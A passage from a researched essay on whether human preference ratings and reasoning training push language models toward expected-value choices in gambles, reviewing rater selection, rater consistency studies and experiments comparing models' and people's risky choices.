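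These accounts describe the well-paid end of the market, partly in the company's own words, and don't describe how these people choose between gambles. If bankers and engineers take favourable gambles more often than other people, hiring them would move the data towards choices that maximise expected value, even if every rater reported her own choice. That is a guess, and doctors or poets might have the opposite effect. Raters' unrepresentative education or income matters to this argument only if it goes with a different attitude to risk.

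Hired raters also supply only part of the data. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives an example from ChatGPT in which an ordinary user picks between two answers. Nobody screened that user, although people who choose to click are hardly a random sample either. Sometimes, as with the preference data for Olmo 3, no person compares the answers.

Some hired raters' judgements may not be used directly to train models. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's report on the generalist and "super" raters who assess Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. Google told the newspaper that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The raters' tastes could still have an indirect influence, because a company that measures its systems this way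 will presumably keep the versions that score well.

Some researchers have tried to recruit a broader range of raters. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Their stated aim was to collect "participatory, representative and individualised" feedback. A later analysis of rater consistency included close to 1,400 of the participants. Broader recruitment addresses the complaint that raters are unrepresentative, but participants still score a model's answers, and they may judge advice by a different standard from the one they apply to their own money.

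### Screening for agreement

The best-documented screening of raters is several years old. When Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors for InstructGPT, they gave candidates a test that measured, among other things, how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several answers to the same prompt.

Today's companies publish less about how they choose raters. Mercor's applicants are interviewed on video by an AI system, and Bianet describes interviewers of this kind as designed to judge how logically a candidate thinks from cadence, enunciation and pacing. If this worked, it would be the closest of the methods described here to selecting raters for rationality, but the pace of someone's speech seems unlikely to show whether they would take a gamble.

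Agreement can also come from instructions. Lambert explains that an AI developer and its data supplier agree on detailed guidance for every task, which people outside the laboratory normally never see. OpenAI released its full InstructGPT instructions for ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. It later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* describes a more recent set, Apple's "Preference Ranking Guidelines", which is about 170 pages long. The latest leaked version dates from January 2025.

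Expert raters agree on much of what will count as good even earlier, before they see an answer. Gold reports that Mercor's specialists consult others in their field, write a rubric, and then grade answers against it. The first deliveries under a new contract also help narrow down the method, and Lambert says much of this data gets thrown out.

The effect of screening on a 70/30 split depends on whom the developer wants raters to agree with. Suppose a screening test included the $40 question. If candidates scored higher for agreeing with one another, those who took the $40 would do better because they are the majority, and the raters who passed would be more risk-averse than the applicants. If candidates scored higher for agreeing with researchers who thought the gamble was the right answer, those who gambled would do better. Both tests would reduce the spread of views, but only the second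 would move the raters towards expected value.

Screening raters may not reduce the spread of their preferences very much. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors who had not taken the screening test to compare the models, and these contractors' preferences were similar to those of the screened raters. Instructions also leave plenty of room for personal judgement. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Buyl and colleagues which found that raters have substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often use it differently.

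### Removing inconsistent raters

Another way to screen raters is to check whether they contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM includes 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical answers to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

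Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, where the rater probably had no preference to report. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Judgements of advice about the $40 choice could easily be constructed preferences. A rater might favour the gamble when she thinks about averages and the sure sum when she thinks about going home with nothing.

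It is less clear how common such contradictions are, because the paper's counts for PRISM differ widely. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) are inconsistent. In an appendix, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) are, at the same threshold for how similar two prompts must be. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, and a perfectly consistent rater would often score those differently.

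Ghafouri and colleagues next tested whether inconsistent raters change the labels that a model would learn from. They measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by dividing the variance of her scores within one theme, such as privacy or child harm, by the variance expected in a random selection of her scores. A ratio well below 1 means that she gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless.

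Filtering out raters with high ratios reportedly flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these flips probably come from using a different group of people, whatever the quality of their judgements, because using only the less consistent half of the raters also changed many verdicts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from that half gave a different verdict for 11 prompts, and panels drawn from the more consistent half did so for 17.

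The paper's abstract also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. In the results section, however, 13.2 points is the gap in average rating between the more and less consistent halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, 6.6 points, assuming both halves contributed the same number of ratings.

The more consistent raters gave higher harm scores on average, so selecting for consistency in this dataset would produce more cautious labels. Someone worried about expected-value maximisers would not expect that result. But judging harm is a different task from choosing between gambles, and the consistency measure is flawed. A rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme gets a higher ratio, and so counts as less consistent, than one who rates them all as severe. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may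 therefore just be more discerning.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

Developers may not notice that labels are unstable. Psychologists use the term *choice blindness* for when people fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters did not notice when their stated preferences had been switched. Reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in standard performance measures.

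### Judging an answer instead of making a choice

By design, raters judge answers instead of choosing for themselves, but it is unclear whether this makes a difference. A rater who reads two replies to the $40 question could imagine herself in the user's place, decide that she would take the money, and prefer the reply that says so. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

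There is some evidence that people judge differently when they know they are training a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people adjusted their responses when they believed a learning system would use them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's capabilities changed which of its actions they preferred. A rater who thinks of an assistant as a reliable calculator might likewise want a calculation from it, even if she would never do one before making the same decision herself.

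The response format can matter too. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which lets a rater call two answers about the same, with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had no midpoint. Without a midpoint, a rater who thinks the $40 and the gamble are both sensible must still favour one. Most developers then reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference and a strong one can get the same label.

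Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far a developer can deliberately shift people's judgements. Their participants compared short stretches of a vehicle's route through a simple game, in which each move lost a point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. The researchers wanted people to judge these stretches by a particular standard. One standard, partial return, favours the stretch that collected more points. Another, regret, favours the stretch with the better decisions, measured by how far each move fell short of the best available move.

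Partial return and regret can rank the outcomes of gambles differently. Suppose one player takes the $40 and another takes the half-chance of $100 and gets nothing. If rewards are counted in dollars, the first player does better on partial return, with $40 against zero. The second does better on regret, which is measured against the decision with the highest expected return. That decision is the gamble, at $50, so the losing gambler has a regret of zero and the player with the $40 has a regret of 10. Teaching raters to judge by regret would therefore teach them to approve of expected-value maximisation, provided the rewards are dollars and not utilities.

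Showing people the calculated scores brought their judgements close to whichever of the two standards the researchers chose, and so did training them to apply the standard themselves. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. When trained people had to apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar task, they did not conform to any one standard, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the cause.

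The experiment shows that instructions could turn risk-averse people into raters who reward expected value, but not that any laboratory's instructions do this. The participants judged routes in a game with a fixed points system, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly set risk aversion aside. They also note that most preference tuning of language models concerns single answers, for which the standards they studied largely coincide.

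### What people expect of other people

Psychologists have found that people expect others to act more rationally than they actually do, which is one reason to think that raters would hold an assistant to a higher standard than themselves. The main evidence for the argument about raters comes from *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which draws on two earlier studies.

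In the first, by Jern and colleagues (2017), participants ranked 47 choices made by another person according to how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. In each choice, the person had picked one group of items, such as several sweets, over any other groups on offer. Choosing X over A and B together is good evidence of liking X, but choosing X when it was the only option is no evidence.

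Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with the conclusions of a model that treats the other person as nearly rational. The model gives option j, with total utility Uⱼ, this probability of being chosen:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to any number of options. The model then infers the utilities that would best explain each choice. Its rankings correlated at 0.98 with the participants' rankings. When the items were electric shocks, which people want to avoid, two versions of the model had correlations of 0.90 and 0.93.

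Participants evidently assumed that other people choose what they like best. But the experiment didn't test whether people expect others to maximise *expected value*, because none of the choices involved chance. Someone who takes the sure $40 because she values it more than the gamble is choosing what she likes best, so she would be perfectly rational under the model.

The second study, by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), did concern risk. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, people predicted that others' choices would be closer to risk-neutral (based only on expected value) than their own were. When people were risk-averse themselves, they predicted milder risk aversion in others, and when they were risk-seeking, they predicted milder risk seeking.

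This finding is the most relevant to the argument but supports only part of it. Suppose that 70 of our hundred people take the $40, but on average they predict that only 60 would. Their predictions are closer to expected value than their choices are, but they still expect most people to take the $40, so ratings that followed these predictions would still favour the safer option.

A rater's prediction can also differ from their recommendation. A rater might predict that a stranger will take the $40 but think the gamble is better advice, or expect him to gamble but wish he would not.

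### Demonstrations and ratings

Liu and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step before predicting human choices, their predictions followed expected value more closely than the real choices did. They hypothesise that training methods may differ in whether they teach a model how people behave or what people expect. Fine-tuning on answers that people have written may teach a model to imitate the writers, which would bring it closer to human behaviour. When people rate answers in a chat, their judgement may instead reflect what they expect from the model. Liu and colleagues do not test this hypothesis.

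The first half may be wrong, because the people who wrote example answers for InstructGPT were trying to show what a good answer looks like, just as they were when they ranked answers. A contractor who would take the money in the $40 question might still work out both averages and recommend the gamble when asked to write a reply. Her answer would show how she advises people, so a model that imitated it would not learn what she would choose for herself.

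The second half combines two kinds of expectation. Jern and colleagues measured what people expect of other people, but raters judge a machine. A rater could think that most people are sensible enough to avoid gambling with $40 and still want a computer program to give them the option with the higher average. Evidence about how people judge one another therefore doesn't show which standard they apply to an assistant.

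Liu and colleagues also mention a cause unrelated to raters. Much of the text that models learn from, such as books and news articles, has been edited to remove mistakes and faulty reasoning. A base model trained on it may therefore overestimate how rationally people decide, even before anyone rates its answers.

### Which advice about a gamble would raters prefer?

The studies so far provide no direct evidence that raters prefer the answer with the higher expected value. The choices in Jern and colleagues' study involved no chance, Faro and Rottenstreich asked for predictions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out risk aversion. A direct test would ask raters to choose between two answers to the $40 question, one recommending the sure sum and the other the gamble, matched for length, tone and arithmetic. The same raters would also say which option they would take themselves, because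 the argument depends on the difference between that choice and the answer they prefer. The test would also need to include other gambles, including some that appeal to most people.

The premise is plausible partly because expected value is easy to check. Experts who have to agree on a rubric will probably favour points they can all verify, and anyone can verify that the gamble pays $50 on average. They would find it harder to agree on how much risk a stranger should accept. The rater also has nothing at stake, because someone else goes without the $40 if the gamble pays nothing.

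But a rater can reward correct arithmetic without rewarding the gamble. An answer can calculate both expected values and then recommend the $40 because the user may not be able to afford to lose it. A rater checking the calculation has no reason to mark that answer down. She might prefer it to one that only compares $50 with $40, and she might like an answer that asks about the user's finances and recommends neither option even more.

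A rater's judgement depends heavily on what she understands by a "helpful" answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. The first might want expected values, while the second might prefer an answer that reassures a nervous user about taking the safe option. These two raters would disagree even if they had identical attitudes to risk, and testing each of them for consistency would not reveal why.

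Raters may also reward caution. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, another company that supplies contractors to AI developers. The guidelines cover subjects such as medical advice and hate speech, and include instructions on when a chatbot should refuse. Chiao told Gold that she steps in when an answer seems misleading or "not quite safe", but also when one seems alarmist. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters saw more harm. These examples don't involve money, so they are no more direct as evidence that raters would favour the sure $40 than the evidence on the other side.

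Comparisons of this kind may also be rare in ordinary preference data. PRISM collects ratings of conversations with chatbots and PluriHarms collects judgements of harm, but neither was designed to find out which gambles people approve of. If few raters see a question like the $40 one, the model's answer would depend on what it learned from other ratings, for example that raters approve of correct calculations or that they don't approve of reckless advice, and these two lessons would favour different answers here.

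The running example illustrates how much depends on the missing measurement. Suppose the hundred people act as raters, and the 30 who would take the gamble all prefer the answer that recommends it. The result then depends on how many of the other 70 also think the gamble is the better advice, although they would take the $40 themselves. The table shows the outcome for β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer. All the rater counts are invented.

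| Raters who would take the $40 but prefer the answer recommending the gamble | All raters who prefer that answer | How often the tuned model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 70 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 10 of 70 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 of 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 of 70 | 55% | 88% |
| 30 of 70 | 60% | 98% |

If 30 of the 70 judge answers by a different standard from the one they use for their own choices, 60% of raters prefer the expected-value answer, and the tuned model gives it about 98% of the time. If only 10 of them do, the ratings are still closer to expected value than the raters' own choices are, but the model recommends the sure $40 about 98% of the time.

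## Language models and people choosing between gambles

Researchers have little direct evidence about which advice on gambles raters prefer, but much more about how finished models choose between gambles. In an early study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made economically rational decisions, meaning ones consistent with maximising some utility function. Later studies compared models' choices with those that maximise expected value, and found that how closely they matched depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before choosing.

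### Predicting 9,831 choices

Liu and colleagues used choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the dataset records the share of answers that went to each option. Liu and colleagues left out problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback, which left 9,831 problems.

They gave models from 2024 three tasks: predict which gamble one person would choose, predict the share of people choosing each gamble, and choose a gamble themselves. They describe the third task as simulating a participant, but the prompt only asks which option "you" choose, so the model is choosing for itself.

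The table shows the first task. "Direct" means the model answered with a single letter. "Reasoned" means it first wrote out its step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus did only the reasoned version of this task.

| Model | Correlation with expected value, direct | Reasoned | Correlation with people, direct | Reasoned | Squared error against people, direct | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
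| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 | – | 0.171 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.199 | 0.164 |

People's choices correlate with the higher-value option at 0.48, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's reasoned predictions. When two series consist of yes-or-no answers, each split about evenly, the mean squared error is the share of problems on which they differ, and the correlation is one minus twice that share. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions differed from the higher-value option in 2.8% of problems, and its direct predictions in 36%. For people, the reported error is 0.258, which fits a correlation of 0.48 if Liu and colleagues counted one choice per problem, presumably the majority's. The majority would then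 have chosen the lower-value option in about 26% of problems.

A model that always followed the majority would turn down the gamble with the higher expected value as often as the majority of people did. GPT-4o turned it down in under 3% of problems, so its reasoned predictions look like expected-value maximisation rather than majority-following.

Reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested with and without it, but increased the squared error for three of them. The clearest case is Llama-3-8B. Its reasoned answers more often favoured the gamble most people chose, but each amounted to a forecast of 0% or 100%. Its direct answers, averaged over at least 15 attempts per problem, gave intermediate shares that were usually closer to the human ones. GPT-4o's error fell with reasoning, but its direct answers came from a single attempt per problem, so they were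 also forecasts of 0% or 100%.

None of these errors is low. The human shares have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, calculated from the published figures, so a forecast of 50% for every problem would have an error of about 0.05, lower than that of any model in the table. GPT-4o's reasoned answers still contain useful information about people, but they are far too confident, which accounts for most of their error. If we read each answer as a forecast that 63% of people will pick the option it names, the error drops from 0.164 to about 0.03.

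Asking for shares in the second task helped a little. With reasoning, the errors of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o fell to 0.12 and 0.13, though their stated shares still correlated at 0.85 with the higher-value option. When the two models chose for themselves after reasoning, their choices correlated with expected value at 0.91 and 0.93.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the share of people giving each answer in 20 datasets, including choices13k. A forecast that treats all options as equally likely scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and models did worse on risky choices than on opinion surveys. Reasoning brought no meaningful gain. A reasoning budget lowered Claude's score to 39.5, and a chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that a chain of thought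 makes the model deliberate too rationally. These scores cover all 20 datasets, so they don't show how reasoning affects predictions about gambles specifically.

### What changes when a model reasons

The correlation between GPT-4o's answers and expected value rises from 0.28 to 0.94 when the model reasons before answering. Its weights are the same in both cases, so tuning alone cannot explain the increase.

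The jump is probably a little smaller than it looks, because a single attempt per problem makes the direct answers noisier. GPT-4-Turbo, whose direct answers were averages, went from 0.41 to 0.93. But random sampling is not the main cause. With sampling switched off, GPT-4o's direct predictions still correlated at only 0.31 with expected value. (The same check lists 0.54 for its reasoned predictions, which clashes with the 0.94. Two values in that column also appear in the results for human choices, so this looks like a copying error. A separate check with six human profiles gave 0.96 to 0.97.)

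The direct answers weren't especially human either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions. Expected utility fitted better than expected value, with an error of 0.114 against 0.161, so the predictions seemed to reflect that people value each extra dollar less than the one before. The best fit (0.098) was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo used the probabilities correctly in most cases and ignored them in the rest. Someone who ignores probabilities treats a 10% chance of $100 like a 50% chance, and would give up a sure $40 for the 10% chance.

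The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the result. All three tasks describe the choice as made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally and compares the averages is roughly following the prompt.

GPT-4o's predictions also depend on who the prompt says is choosing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the person in the prompt with a monkey, GPT-4o's chain-of-thought predictions correlated less with expected value (0.87) and more with people's real choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles). GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational behaviour when using a chain of thought, but it predicted too little of it for people.

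Preference tuning could still have shaped how the models reason in writing. If raters approve of worked calculations, a tuned model will tend to calculate whenever it can write out its reasoning. All the models in this experiment had already been tuned as assistants, so it cannot show whether a base model's reasoning would lead to the same choices.

### Inferring what someone likes

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed the task. They gave the models the ranking task from Jern and colleagues' study, which involves inferring what a person likes from her choices of sweets or electric shocks. GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so each model compared all 1,081 pairs, and Liu and colleagues ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won.

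With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking with reasoning also correlated more strongly with people's than with the best-matching rational model's (0.74), so GPT-4o shares something with human judgement that the rational model leaves out.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models, like people, expect others to act rationally. That may explain why a model's behaviour can seem human to an observer even when it differs from what people do. But none of these choices involved risk, so GPT-4o could agree completely with people about who likes which sweets and still misjudge how many would take a sure $40.

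### Reasoning models and conversational models

If reasoning produces expected-value choices, models that developers have trained to reason should make them without a special prompt. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, provide evidence of this. They compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary chooser, *economicus*, who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. All of them faced variations on three pairs of options, presented once as gains and once as losses:

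| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The leading commercial models fell into two clusters. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with *economicus* between 0.86 and 1, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The human correlation was only 0.14. Ge and colleagues attribute this largely to having picked pairs of gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

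The conversational models did not choose much like people, however. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the order of the two options often changed a conversational model's answer, but people and reasoning models were much less affected. Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether a choice involved gains or losses.

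The gambles used probably exaggerate the gap between the clusters. In the first pair, the expected values differ by about 1%, so finding the better option requires multiplication. A conversational model that picks the wrong one may not have done the calculation, so its choice is weak evidence of its attitude to risk. Its sensitivity to order also suggests guesswork more than caution.

Both clusters were more decisive than the human group, meaning that a model's repeated answers to the same question were less evenly divided than the answers of the 360 people. Conversational models therefore show a loss of spread without much pull towards expected value.

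### Stated odds and past results

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. To imitate experience, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. All the leading models then moved away from *economicus* and towards people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only slightly, while the conversational models and the open reasoning models, which anyone can download, moved a long way.

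The new resemblance arose partly because people moved closer to *economicus* when they saw payoff histories. For the models, the most likely explanation is that the calculation gets harder. With stated odds, a model can find the higher expected value in one or two multiplications, but when it sees only past payoffs, it has to tally them first. A model that maximises expected value in a textbook lottery may therefore not do so when it has to estimate the odds from data.

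When Ge and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence explanation, most conversational models moved closer to *economicus*, but asking for a mathematical explanation often had a smaller effect. A difference in prompts may explain why this seems to conflict with the effect of reasoning in choices13k. Liu and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the answer, whereas Ge and colleagues asked for a choice "plus" an explanation and did not control which came first, so some explanations may have come too late to influence the choice.

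### Tests of newer models

For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) collected choices from nine tuned models in June 2026. Each choice was between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums up to £12. They told the models to select the option they would prefer and did not mention maximising money. They made many of the choices hard by setting the sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value in at least half of the choices that involved only gains or only losses.

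| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took it when its expected value was lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 23% |

GPT-4o-mini, the ninth model, took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. The five models that followed expected value most closely include OpenAI's reasoning models, and those that followed it less closely include older chat models, which fits the division that Ge and colleagues found. However, the models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

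When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure one. They would take a sure $50 over a 50% chance of $100, but most would probably switch to the gamble if the sure sum fell to $40. At that point, 70 of the hundred people in the running example would still take the sure sum. The models also showed little loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of gains. Marks and Vollberg recruited no human participants of their own, but earlier research on people put the figure at about 2.

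They also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, without claiming that models feel anything. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated one amount at a time, their ratings rose very slowly, roughly as the amount raised to the power of 0.2. When they rated all the amounts together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, which is close to a straight line. Someone who valued money according to the first set of ratings would take the sure $40, while someone who used the second set would gamble. The models always chose between two options shown side by side, and their choices were much closer to the second set. The same weights again produced both human-looking and expected-value-like results, depending on how researchers asked.

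Results from other tasks are less uniform. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six recent models and 100 people navigate a drone, prioritise patients and allocate investments. Participants first judged how risky a situation was, then chose how boldly to act. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, although a sample of six will usually span a narrower range than a sample of 100. A stable order like this would be surprising if training pushed every model to a single attitude to risk.

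*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares how often models and people gamble in a task where an expected-value maximiser would gamble on 55% of trials. People were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4 in one comparison and from GPT-4.1 in two others, but they differed from the remaining models each time. Matching people's overall rate is a weak test because a model can gamble as often as people do while picking different gambles.

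### Reasoning training or preference tuning?

The most direct evidence about training comes from open models that developers release in both conversational and reasoning versions. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs: Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant, the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B, and the "Instruct" and "Think" versions of Olmo-3-7B. The reasoning version was closer to *economicus* in every pair. They also estimated how reliably each model chooses the option it values more, on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1,000 (the highest value they allowed). When the odds were stated, the conversational versions scored 8, 48 and 220, and all three reasoning versions scored 1,000.

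Preference tuning made little difference in the same study. Ge and colleagues tested copies of Olmo 3 saved after instruction tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With stated odds, Olmo-3-7B-Think was already at 1,000 after instruction tuning. The conversational version became less deterministic, falling from 318 to 301 after DPO and to 220 after reinforcement learning. They found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning and suggest that the two versions diverge mainly during instruction tuning.

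Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect, but their results include one exception. When Olmo-3-7B-Think was given payoff histories instead of odds, its score rose from 21 after instruction tuning to 1,000 after DPO. The larger 32B version showed no such jump because it had already reached 1,000 before DPO. The exception could be a quirk of fitting four parameters to a few gambles, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as precise.

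The Allen Institute began instruction-tuning the conversational 7B version from a copy of the reasoning version that had already been instruction-tuned. The conversational model had therefore received that reasoning training too, but further tuning left it much less like *economicus*. Reasoning training evidently doesn't create a preference for expected value that always survives later tuning. A simpler explanation is that models choose by expected value when they calculate before answering, and that reasoning training gets them to calculate without being told to.

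This account also fits the choices13k results, where a prompt alone produced the effect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports results consistent with this account from a different task, a game in which players gather evidence and draw conclusions from it. With more reasoning effort, the same models matched or outperformed 50 human players at drawing conclusions, but their evidence gathering improved less.

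But a model that calculates the expected values correctly will not necessarily choose the gamble. It also needs a rule that the option with the higher expected value is better. In choices13k the prompt may have supplied this rule, but the models that Marks and Vollberg tested mostly followed it without such a prompt. They could have learned it from mathematics problems, where comparing two expected values is usually enough to find the answer. They could also have learned it from raters who preferred answers that chose the option with the higher expected value.

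The Olmo 3 results are evidence against the second explanation only for Olmo 3, and no human raters compared the answers in its DPO data. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested base models on gambles, so their results cannot show how much of the tendency exists before tuning. Reasoning is still the better-supported explanation for expected-value choices, because turning it on changes the same model's choices and no study here shows preference tuning having that effect. To find out whether raters taught models the rule, researchers would need to let one model reason both before and after tuning on human comparisons, and check whether the earlier version also takes the gamble.

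## Predicting human decisions before and after tuning

The main studies of models' own choices between gambles left out base models, but researchers have compared base and tuned models at predicting what people will do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models, each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 recorded human decisions. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But tuned models were better at predicting choices between lotteries, the case that matters most for the claim about expected value.

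### Four families of repeated games

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the human accepts or refuses each offer (1,788 decisions). In each of the 20 rounds of persuasion, a seller describes a product of uncertain quality and the human decides whether to buy it (3,180 decisions). In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and the human can accept, refuse or take an outside deal (1,182 decisions). The other 3,900 decisions come from ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. The opponent was always a language model or a strategy derived from one. Participants in the first three games did not know this, and those in the other two knew only that it was possible.

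Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules, the participant's role and the game so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision as the next word. If a model assigned 60% to "accept" and 30% to "reject", with the rest on other words, its forecast of acceptance was 60/90, or 67%. They then correlated the forecasts with what people did and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

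They excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. This removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons, but the base models also led without the filters:

| Game | Base wins | Tuned wins | Base wins, no filters | Tuned wins, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
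| Persuasion | 32 | 4 | 87 | 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 | 94 | 26 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 | 99 | 21 |
| All | 213 | 22 | 380 | 100 |

Some of the gaps are large. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.39 before tuning and −0.27 after, so the tuned model tended to assign a higher probability to acceptance when people were more likely to refuse. Even 0.39 is modest, although a forecaster could get close to 1 on single yes-or-no decisions only if people were almost perfectly predictable.

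The 235 comparisons are not fully independent. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 97 of them, and some models appear in more than one pair. The reported significance tests treat every comparison as separate evidence, so their p-values (below 10⁻⁴⁰ overall) are too small. Base models still predicted human decisions better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families, so the direction of the result is hard to dispute.

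### Prompt format and model size

Chat models take input in a template that marks off the instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies, while base models take plain text. In the main results, each model received its usual format, so the format could have caused the difference. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's template, which the base model had never trained on. Both ratios are lower than the original 9.7 to 1, so format may explain part of the lead, but most of it has another cause.

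The standard prompt also describes the participant's situation without asking for a forecast, so a tuned model might give the decision it would make itself. Shapira and colleagues checked this by telling the models to predict what a participant had decided, and base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Telling the models to play selfishly or follow their gut made little difference either. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable data, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

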